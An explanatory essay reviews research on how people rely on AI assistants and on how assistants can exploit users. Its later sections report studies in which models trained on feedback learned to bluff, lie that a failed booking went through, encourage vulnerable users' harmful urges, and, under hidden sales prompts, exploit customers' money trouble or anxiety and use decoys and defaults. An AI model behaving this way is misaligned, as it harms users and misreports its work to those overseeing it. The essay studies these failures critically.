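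Trust in an assistant can concern its competence or its aims. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit them, when its developer has designed it to favour hotels and airlines that paid for access. Even a perfect record on departure times would not show whether this assistant ranks hotels fairly. An assistant without such a commercial incentive can still make mistakes, such as misreading a lease.

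Manzini and colleagues ask the same two questions about developers, who may lack the skill to make an assistant safe or may have commercial reasons to put other goals ahead of the user's interests. Some philosophers object that nobody can really trust a machine, because it has no motives or commitments and so cannot let a person down. Manzini and colleagues answer that people experience the relationship as one of trust and become vulnerable because of it, whatever the machine's inner workings. In their account, trust is justified when the evidence available to the user gives good reason for it. Justified trust can therefore be mistaken, as when a patient trusts a doctor whose certificates turn out to be forged.

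Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Both terms describe results, whereas appropriate reliance describes a decision. It means accepting or rejecting output in the way that gives the best expected result, given what the user can know and the time and effort of checking. A tourist who accepts a museum's closing time from an assistant that is nearly always right about such things has relied on it appropriately, even on the day it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Their reliance was inappropriate because they knew how to look up a case and a great deal depended on the citations being real.

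### Why less overreliance may not help

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer scores 80, but their overreliance rate is 100 per cent because they accepted all 20 wrong answers.

A more sceptical user rejects 16 of the answers, of which 8 were right and 8 were wrong. They work out those 16 alone and get half of them right:

72 + 8 = 80

The sceptical user accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, so overreliance falls from 100 to 60 per cent. But underreliance rises from zero to 10 per cent, the score stays the same, and the user has to answer 16 questions without help. The user still chose which answers to reject better than chance would have. Sixteen random rejections would have removed about 13 right answers and 3 wrong ones, for a score of about 75.

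Rejecting an assistant's answer improves the result only when the user has a better one. The assistant was right on half of the 16 answers the user rejected, and the user's own answers were also right on half, so rejecting them didn't change the score. If the user had looked up those 16 questions in a good reference book and got 15 right, they would have scored 87. A warning that only makes people more suspicious can therefore reduce overreliance without making anyone more accurate.

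Checking also takes time. Let r be the probability that the assistant is right, H the harm from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that always settles the matter. Checking is worthwhile when:

(1 − r) × H > c

If an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time and checking an answer takes two minutes, the user should check when a mistake would be worse for them than losing ten minutes. Most trivia isn't worth checking by this standard, but a tenant about to give notice should read the notice clause in the lease.

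### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the assistant's. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it can't separate people who followed the assistant from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice, then count how often people switch. For numerical estimates they can calculate the weight of advice:

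weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a repair will cost £100, the assistant suggests £200 and they settle on £150, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway from their guess to the suggestion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people typically give advice from other people a weight of about a third.

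These measures don't suit conversations well. Many people consult an assistant because they have no first answer, and a long reply may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next. A user can also accept an assistant's argument but reject its recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome instead, counting it as appropriate if the person achieved what they wanted. This works for a wider range of uses, but it again makes the judgment depend partly on luck, since the tourist at the closed museum would count as having overrelied.

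### The disappearance of "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know something can also decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to see whether an assistant affects this choice. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers wanted the assistant to be wrong, so they chose details that online text rarely mentions. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered nearly all the questions incorrectly.

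In one experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions when they had no assistant and 6 per cent when they could consult one. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved answers. The figures were then 44 and 3 per cent.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

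| Version of the experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| People rated their confidence | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment rule shown with every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Payment rule shown with every question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
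| AI advice appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI advice appeared automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people with the assistant were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6. Putting money at stake made people consult the assistant slightly less (in one experiment, on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4) and made people with the assistant more accurate. But it did little to increase how often they answered "I don't know", which was less common with the assistant. When the payment rule appeared with every question, judging by the averages, people lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the assistant and about 36 cents with it.

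### What wrong advice can and cannot show

When advice is usually right, following it is mostly sensible, so researchers can't easily tell whether people think about the advice before following it. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by using wrong advice. They argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be explained as sensible delegation, because the tool wasn't reliable.

However, the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the assistant fail. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Someone whose experience suggested that assistants get 70 per cent of film questions right should have answered every time. Where no money was at stake, participants lost nothing by answering wrongly. Appropriate reliance depends on what the user can know, so many of these people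 may have decided reasonably and been unlucky in the questions.

The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. People without the assistant got more than a quarter of the questions right, so a similar share of the others presumably remembered the detail or could have guessed it. Many of them must have given up a right answer for a wrong one. People with money at stake did better with the same advice, which shows that they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Looking up answers elsewhere could explain part of that improvement, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone did.

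An experiment with wrong advice can show what happens when an assistant fails and the user gets no warning, but not how often that happens or whether people are worse off overall for having the assistant. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same film questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

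### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested both right and wrong AI advice, which gives a better idea of the balance between the benefits and harms of reliance. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In cognitive offloading, by contrast, a person hands over a defined task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

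Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the main experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone. The others could open a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

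People with access to the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Across all puzzles, including those for which they never opened it, they solved 71.0 per cent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 45.8 per cent for people working alone. Their overall confidence was 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

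Even so, these people did slightly better with the chatbot. With one that was right half the time, they scored about 51 per cent on average, 5 points more than people working alone. If they had relied on other chatbots in the same way, any that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time would have helped them. This threshold is low because the puzzles are designed to fool people, and it would be much higher for a tax lawyer asking about tax.

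Shaw and Nave probably overstate surrender, because they count every case where someone followed a wrong answer. Across the three experiments, that was 73 per cent of the cases where people consulted a wrong chatbot. Many people would have reached the same wrong answer on their own, and the count includes people who thought hard and still found it convincing. The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. Wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points overall, and people consulted the chatbot about half the time, so they lost about 27 correct answers for every 100 consultations. They followed the wrong advice about 80 times in 100, so in most of those cases they would probably have been wrong anyway.

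In a second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, time pressure reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice still solved 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. An assistant can be most useful when someone is in a hurry, which is also when they are least able to catch its mistakes. These users chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may also differ from the others in ways that affected their results.

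A third experiment paid some people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been correct. These people rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice they saw, compared with 20 per cent for people without payment or feedback, and followed 92 per cent of the right advice, compared with 88 per cent. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than more suspicious of all advice, as in the example of 100 questions. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and people outside a laboratory seldom learn straight away whether an answer was right.

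In the first experiment, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### Sources and explanations

Explanations and links to sources might help people judge an assistant's answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Some replies gave only the answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

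The first two columns of figures show how often people ended up with the correct answer. The last two combine these rates, first for an assistant that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and then for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent column assumes that people would respond to the assistant's replies in the same way as in the experiment.

| What the reply contained | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average, right 50% of the time | Estimate, right 90% of the time |
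|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, people with sources alone did nearly twice as well as people with an explanation alone.

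Sources alone are still not the best choice for every assistant, because people also reject more right answers when there is no explanation, and an accurate assistant gives many more right answers. In these data, sources alone give the best average if the assistant is right less than about 57 per cent of the time, and an explanation with sources does better above that. Today's assistants are well above that level on most everyday questions. The threshold is only a rough guide, because people might treat a more accurate assistant differently. Kim and colleagues also chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones.

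Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. This difference may arise because more careful people click more. Most of those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, even though the links were real and mostly accurate. After opening a page, they still had to find the relevant sentence and notice that it contradicted the assistant.

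Links can also make a reply look more credible to people who don't open them, and several participants wrote that links had this effect. Ordinary assistants sometimes cite pages that don't support what they say, so such links could increase overreliance, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

Explanations for wrong answers were more useful when their errors were visible. Three of the twelve contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People got 30.3 per cent of these questions right, compared with 16.7 per cent when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. Because there were only three such explanations, the difference may partly reflect the questions. But it fits with the study by Friedman and colleagues, where readers could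 catch errors in the same way.

Some participants in an earlier part of the research thought such explanations described how the assistant had reached its answer, but a language model's explanation may not do that. It gives reasons why the answer could be correct, and a model can write convincing reasons for a wrong answer too. Kim and colleagues generated the explanations in their experiment by asking ChatGPT why each answer, right or wrong, was correct.

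### Friendly replies and checking tools

The tone of a reply doesn't indicate its accuracy, but it can affect whether people believe it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) compared chatbots with different levels of warmth. People were no more or less likely to check the warm chatbot's answers, and warmth had no significant effect on their accuracy overall. But when the chatbots were wrong, people agreed more with the warm one. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining their choices, and the researchers conclude that it influences people without their noticing. That is plausible, but some participants may have noticed the warmth and not mentioned it because they thought it was unimportant.

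A larger experiment found a similar effect with false health claims. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes how Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false claims more credible when the assistant wrote more conversationally.

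Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to press a button that checked the claim before they could continue, some could press it if they wished, and the rest had neither. Trust fell among people who pressed the button, but not among those who only saw the icon. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed the button, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants used links on about a quarter of the occasions when they had them. Pressing one button takes less effort than reading three web pages, which may explain some of the difference.

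Every reply in this experiment was false, so more scepticism was always an improvement. The results can't show whether a checking tool would also help people accept true claims that sound odd. People who chose to press the button may already have had doubts.

Showing sources next to the text doesn't guarantee careful reading. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed 338 people AI-generated health information alongside the text it came from. People trusted correct information more than incorrect information, but the difference was smaller among those who said they depended more on AI. Highlighting the critical passages had no significant effect on trust. Participants reported their own dependency, so the experiment can't show that relying on AI makes people worse at telling correct information from incorrect information. People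 who find health information hard to judge may also come to depend on AI.

A persona designed to suit one group of users may discourage another from checking. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health, in either a friendly or a scientific style. One of the assistant's three replies contained an error, and the linked pages had the correct information. Two-thirds of the participants didn't click any links. People given the friendly version went to the source pages more often, but they weren't more accurate, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in reliance or trust.

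The researchers also measured health literacy, meaning how easily people find, understand and use health information. People with low health literacy clicked on fewer links than people with high health literacy when using the friendly assistant, but more when using the scientific one. Only 17 people were in the low group, split between the two versions, and four participants visited source pages more than 20 times each. Because a handful of people could have produced this pattern, it justifies testing a persona on users with different levels of knowledge but is not yet enough to choose one.

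### Stating uncertainty

The most direct way to help people decide what to check would be to tell them how likely each answer is to be wrong. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the user has time to check 50. If they choose at random, and checking always finds the right answer, they will correct about 10 mistakes and score 90. Now suppose the assistant is still right on 80 questions but marks half of its answers as fairly uncertain, and that it is right on 65 per cent of those and 95 per cent of the others. By checking the uncertain half, where most of the mistakes are, the user corrects 17 or 18 of them and scores 97 or 98.

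Assistants don't usually tell users how likely an answer is to be correct. A model may give an answer a probability of 60 per cent but state it as plain fact in its reply. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people read plain statements as confident ones, so a user may think the answer almost certain. Training can widen this gap, because raters often prefer confident-sounding replies whether or not they are correct. The model's probabilities may also be wrong. Answers given a probability of 60 per cent should be right about six times in ten, but researchers still struggle to get reliable probabilities from language models.

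A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help users decide which replies to trust, since it applies equally to all of them. Degachi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's trust was affected by how assertively the assistant wrote, but not by disclaimers about its limitations. Kim and colleagues say that some ways of showing uncertainty have helped people rely on models more appropriately and others have not. The wording therefore needs testing with users. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

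Without such signals, people have to guess from experience, and experience with one subject can mislead them about another. Ibrahim and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Steyvers and Kumar, to support the view that people often misjudge where a language model will succeed or fail. A person who is good at chemistry probably knows some physics, but a model's strength in one subject may not extend to a related one. Someone who has watched an assistant translate a contract perfectly may assume, perhaps wrongly, that it can also count the days in the notice period.

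### Does deference become reasonable as assistants improve?

If an assistant is right far more often than its user, the user will usually make fewer mistakes by accepting its answers than by insisting on independent judgment. This is a strong objection to concerns about overreliance. Shaw and Nave's participants gained on average from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and current assistants are far more accurate than that on most factual questions. If an assistant is right 99 per cent of the time and checking an answer takes two minutes, a user will spend on average more than three hours checking for each mistake they find. It is reasonable to skip those checks for recipes and film trivia.

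Ibrahim and colleagues reply that mistakes become harder to detect as systems improve, because the outputs become more convincing, and that people will still have to oversee the systems for legal and social reasons. This is a good argument against counting on users' alertness. But if users can hardly ever spot a mistake, urging them to be vigilant won't achieve much, and the case for deferring to the assistant on ordinary questions becomes stronger. Better ways to check answers, such as a direct link to the relevant clause or a test that a program has to pass, would help more.

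The objection is weaker when a mistake would be serious. If an assistant is 99 per cent accurate and checking takes two minutes, checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would be worse for the user than losing 200 minutes. Mistakes in recipes are rarely that serious, but mistakes about a dose of medicine or a decision to leave a flat easily can be. Greater accuracy raises this threshold but does not remove it. Pointing the user to the exact place to look lowers it by making the check quicker.

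An assistant may also be less accurate for a particular user than in tests, as happened in the trial by Bean and colleagues. A user who has described only part of a problem should trust the reply less, however good the model is. Users may know things that no assistant could, such as what their landlord agreed to on the phone, and should not dismiss what they know because a reply sounds certain.

Reliance that is reasonable for each user can still be risky for everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many organisations use the same system, a weakness in it can cause failures in all of them. A hundred doctors working independently will mostly make different mistakes, which colleagues may catch. If they all defer to one assistant, the same error reaches all their patients and nobody is left with a different opinion. Even though each doctor might be right to defer, the hospitals would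 still need some people to check its answers independently.

Accuracy also shows only that an assistant is competent. Users can check individual facts, but they can hardly tell from their own conversations whether the assistant favours a company that paid its developer, because each recommendation may look sensible. Manzini and colleagues argue that justified trust needs evidence from the assistant's design, its developer's practices and outside regulation. Patients rely on surgeons in much the same way. Few can judge a surgeon's skill or motives, but they know that others have checked the surgeon's qualifications and can take away the right to operate.

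## How an assistant can exploit a user's limits

### Gaining from a limit

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model as an airline's chat assistant. A customer mentioned that money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund in all 20 tries. The researchers then instructed the model, in a prompt hidden from the customer, to promote the voucher. It strongly recommended the voucher and gave the customer's shortage of money as the reason.

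An assistant exploits a user when it, or whoever runs it, gains something through one of the user's limits. The gain may be a sale, more time in the chat, or a higher score in training. The limit may be short attention, missing knowledge, a mental shortcut, or distress that makes it hard to think.

An airline's assistant could honestly promote a voucher if it covered a flight the customer already planned to take, because the argument would hold up however carefully the customer checked it. An assistant might also recommend the voucher because it misread the fare rules. That would leave the customer just as badly off, but such errors should favour the customer about as often as the airline, while exploitation would consistently favour the airline. Sycophancy reinforces what the user already believes, and it becomes exploitation when the assistant agrees in order to earn a good rating. An assistant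 can also exploit users by convincing them of something new, such as that a voucher suits someone who is short of cash.

### Whether exploitation requires intent

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues analyse manipulation by four features: an incentive to influence someone, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible whether or not it does.

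One reason to count only intentional acts as manipulation is that a system trying out replies at random may mislead someone once, which looks more like an accident. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and a language model's expectations about the world are hard to read from its internal workings. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers' aims or the purpose of the product, or relying on foreseeable harm, as the law of negligence does.

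If exploitation is defined by gain, an assistant can exploit users without intending to, as long as the gain helps explain why the behaviour continues. For example, if an assistant misleads customers because misleading replies scored well in training, it exploits them even if it has nothing like a plan.

Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points to guilt trips as a difficulty for this view, since they can work on people who see what is happening. For example, a companion chatbot can keep a lonely user online longer by openly pleading with them not to log off.

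Harm is difficult to use as a test for exploitation because people disagree about what is harmful. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to opt out. Some would call that a benefit, and others would say it bypasses people's judgment.

### Why training can reward bluffing

An assistant can learn to exploit its users without being instructed to. Training on human feedback favours replies that raters approve, and raters approve some wrong answers because they have little time and can't check everything. If training rewards those answers, the assistant will get better at seeming right without being right more often. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines as getting a high predicted reward without a correspondingly high true value.

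The simplest case is an assistant that doesn't know the answer. Let a be the probability that raters approve a right answer, w the probability that they approve a wrong one, and n the probability that they approve "I don't know". If the assistant's guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns more approval than admitting ignorance when:

p × a + (1 − p) × w > n

Suppose raters approve of 90 per cent of right answers (a = 0.9), 40 per cent of wrong answers (w = 0.4) and 20 per cent of "I don't know" responses (n = 0.2). A guess with no chance of being right then wins approval twice as often as "I don't know". If raters approve of wrong answers more often than "I don't know", and of right answers at least as often as wrong ones, guessing wins more approval however little the assistant knows. If raters became more careful, so that w fell to 0.1 and n rose to 0.3, guessing would win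 more approval only when the assistant had more than a 25 per cent chance of being right.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which raises w and lowers n, the wrong direction for both. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests reward a lucky guess over an admission of uncertainty, so models score better by guessing. They propose changing how the main tests are marked, because adding a few new tests of honesty would leave the incentive in place.

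Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured the effect in a simulated shop. A user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of features, and in some versions the entry for the cheapest product is blank. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction:

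| What the table showed about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the entry was blank, the share of replies that expressed uncertainty fell from 62.3 to 9.7 per cent. The researchers estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had weakened the connection between those beliefs and the model's claims, but had done little to confuse the model about the facts. Another language model classified the replies, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the change.

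### Two early demonstrations

Two papers from 2024 showed that training can produce this kind of behaviour even when no one instructs the model to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

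In another task, users talked about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Only 2 per cent of them would rate encouragement highly. The trained model encouraged those users and gave appropriate advice to the others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change from the original model, because they rarely include the cues that set off the behaviour. The study shows that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few, but all its users were simulated, so it can't show how many real people would give such ratings.

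In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human judges had three minutes to assess each answer and ten to assess each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. Training raised the judges' approval by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for the answers and 14.3 for the programs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

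Wrong outputs became more convincing. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. For programs, the share rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. Some answers cited invented statistics. The faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests the judges wrote.

### The failed replication

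Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result came from flaws in the training. The original code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could score answers only by how plausible they sounded, and the model being trained had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly.

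Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories, a newer model and some other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories off again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They used no human judges and didn't repeat the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

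Wen's team defend the set-up in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They say that many developers also have to shorten texts, and that real raters don't have time to read long documents either. This fairly describes some rating work, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard and didn't mention shortening the texts.

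Both sides accept that training on feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. They disagree about how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training with paid raters. The replication suggests that training favours accuracy when the model has the information it needs, since correct answers usually win more approval. Bluffing should be most common where the assistant can't find the answer and the rater can't check it. Ratings from ordinary users are riskier than those from paid raters, partly because the assistant has some information about the person who will rate it. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on such ratings, is the best-known case outside the laboratory.

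### Checkable answers, better raters and AI reviewers

One solution is to reward only answers that a program or an answer key can check. When Wen and colleagues did this in a control run, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This works for arithmetic and much of programming, but no answer key exists for advice about a quarrel or a career. Rewarding only checkable answers also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right raises the model's expected score, so wrong answers have to lose points.

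Raters might also judge advice better if they knew its outcome. Someone who is told that a television has the feature they want will be pleased with the advice, but not when the television arrives without that feature. *RLHS* (2025) describes a method in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. In three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people, assistants trained this way served users' interests better than those trained on immediate reactions, and users remained satisfied. The method depends on simulating the outcome correctly, which is much harder for choosing a career than for buying a television.

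A second language model can help raters by looking for problems they would miss. Williams and colleagues used one to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model mainly switched from lying about bookings, which the reviewer could recognise, to talking users out of booking, which looked like ordinary advice. Adding general safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. An AI reviewer makes it harder for a model to deceive raters, but training can still reinforce harmful behaviour that the reviewer overlooks.

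### Steering a choice without a false statement

An assistant can also exploit people through the options it lists. Suppose someone asks a shop's assistant for a cordless vacuum cleaner. Model A costs £120 and runs for 30 minutes, while model B costs £200 and runs for 50. The better choice depends on the size of the customer's home. The assistant then adds model C, which costs £230 and runs for 45 minutes. C is worse than B on both price and running time, so nobody should buy it, but it runs for longer than A.

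C is a decoy, an inferior option that makes the similar option B look good, because B is plainly better than C and A isn't. Liu gives the example of a student who asks for study resources and is offered a free textbook, a reasonably priced course and an overpriced "platinum package". The package makes the course look like the safe, balanced choice.

The same reply can exploit several other biases. If the assistant mentions C first, its price becomes an anchor that makes £200 seem moderate. The assistant can describe the extra £80 for B as "22p a day for a year", which is correct but makes the difference feel trivial. It can also make B the default by ending with "I've put model B in your basket."

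The formula for bounded choice, P(a) ∝ q(a) exp(κ U(a)), shows how much a default could matter. In an invented example that leaves out C, customers value A one unit more than B, and κ is 1. If they would pick either model equally often without thinking, 73 per cent buy A. If 80 per cent would accept B without thinking because it is already in the basket, only 40 per cent buy A. If the shop earns £10 on each A and £40 on each B, this default raises its profit per 100 customers from about £1,810 to £2,790. It also raises the number who leave with the model they like less from 27 to about 60, without the assistant telling them anything false.

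The decoy is harder to explain with the formula. In the formula, the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is on the list, so C can change those odds only by changing how people value A and B or which one they would pick without thinking.

A decoy can also appear by accident, because the shop stocks a poor product. It becomes exploitation if the assistant keeps listing C because it sells more of B. The difference will rarely be visible in a single conversation, though comparing many lists might reveal it.

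### Predicting who will be biased

An assistant can steer users more effectively if it can tell when they are susceptible. Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested whether assistants can do this in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. A chatbot gave each of the 1,648 people in the final samples one of six classic choice problems, three about framing and three about defaults. Before that, half had an easy chat with yes-or-no questions, and the rest had a demanding one in which they had to compare performers' fees and ratings and remember the details.

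Default effects appeared in two of the three problems after both kinds of chat. For example, people were more inclined to choose a college job if they already held it. Two of the three framing effects were statistically clear only after the demanding chat. A long, complicated conversation may therefore leave people more easily swayed by how an assistant words the next choice.

The researchers then had language models predict each person's choice from their background and the chat so far. For a choice between public transport and a car, GPT-4.1 was right 63 per cent of the time with the chat and 47 per cent without it. For an investment decision, the figures were 76 and 62 per cent. In the other four problems, the chat didn't significantly help. GPT-5, though newer, was worse than GPT-4.1 at reproducing which problems biased people's choices.

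These models seem to have based their predictions on the kind of conversation rather than on the individual. When the researchers replaced people's own replies in the chat with random text, accuracy hardly changed. A seller could still use such predictions, since it might be enough to know that customers give in more easily after a tiring exchange.

An assistant can use the same prediction to help a user or exploit them. If it expects a tired user to be swayed by wording, it can describe the options in two ways or suggest deciding tomorrow, or it can choose that moment to offer an extended warranty. Which one it does depends on what its developer or operator rewards. Work by Williams and colleagues suggests that nobody needs to build a separate predictor, because training on ratings can teach a model to recognise susceptible users.

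### Assistants with something to sell

An AI adviser with a hidden sales goal can change what people decide. Sabour (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed purchases and emotional problems with an AI adviser. The adviser was neutral for some people, had a hidden objective for others, and had both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics for the rest. Both manipulative advisers shifted people's choices, and the hidden objective alone could be as effective as the objective combined with the tactics. Jiang and colleagues, describing this line of work, report that hidden objectives raised the odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold, and that people still rated the advisers as helpful.

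"Dark patterns" are designs that steer people against their own interests. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sort chatbots' dark patterns by whether they distort what users believe, keep them talking or steer their decisions. DarkBench, a 2025 test, found such patterns in chatbots' replies. Jiang and colleagues tested newer models for one form of steering, in which an assistant uses what a customer has disclosed against them.

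The study gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. It first recorded which option a model recommended with no sales goal, then told the model to promote the other one. Each customer message came in two versions, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." If the sales goal made a model use the customer's finances as a sales argument more often with the first version than with the second, the model was targeting the customer's poverty and not just selling hard.

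Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were told to, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The nine open models pushed that option in 54.1 per cent of replies when given an openly stated goal, and in 13.9 per cent without a goal. The three Gemini models, given the goal, pushed it in 86.5 to 91.4 per cent. In the open models, the goal raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they did.

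The models used different methods depending on the customer's weakness. They usually offered anxious customers relief and told those short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment. When the instructions described the goal as company policy, in one reply a model talked a customer out of getting a second opinion before spinal surgery.

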